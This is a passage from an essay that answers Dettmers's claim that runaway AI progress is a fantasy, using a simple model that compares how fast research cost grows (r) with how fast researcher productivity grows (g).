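The same is true of runaway progress, which Dettmers calls a fantasy because improvements need exponentially growing resources. Suppose each improvement takes r times as much research as the last and makes AI researchers g times as productive. Each improvement then takes r/g times as long as the one before. If r is 2 and g is 3, each takes a third less time than the last, and progress accelerates until it meets some limit. If r is 2 and g is 1.5, each takes a third longer, and progress slows. Dettmers's premise means that r is greater than one, which Forethought could accept, but his conclusion requires r to be greater than g. In September 2026 he reported that agents had cut a year's engineering and experiments to weeks, sometimes days, and that the hard part was now making the results fit together. If that is typical of AI research, g could be large, but this is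 one professor's account of his own laboratory, and he did not estimate r.
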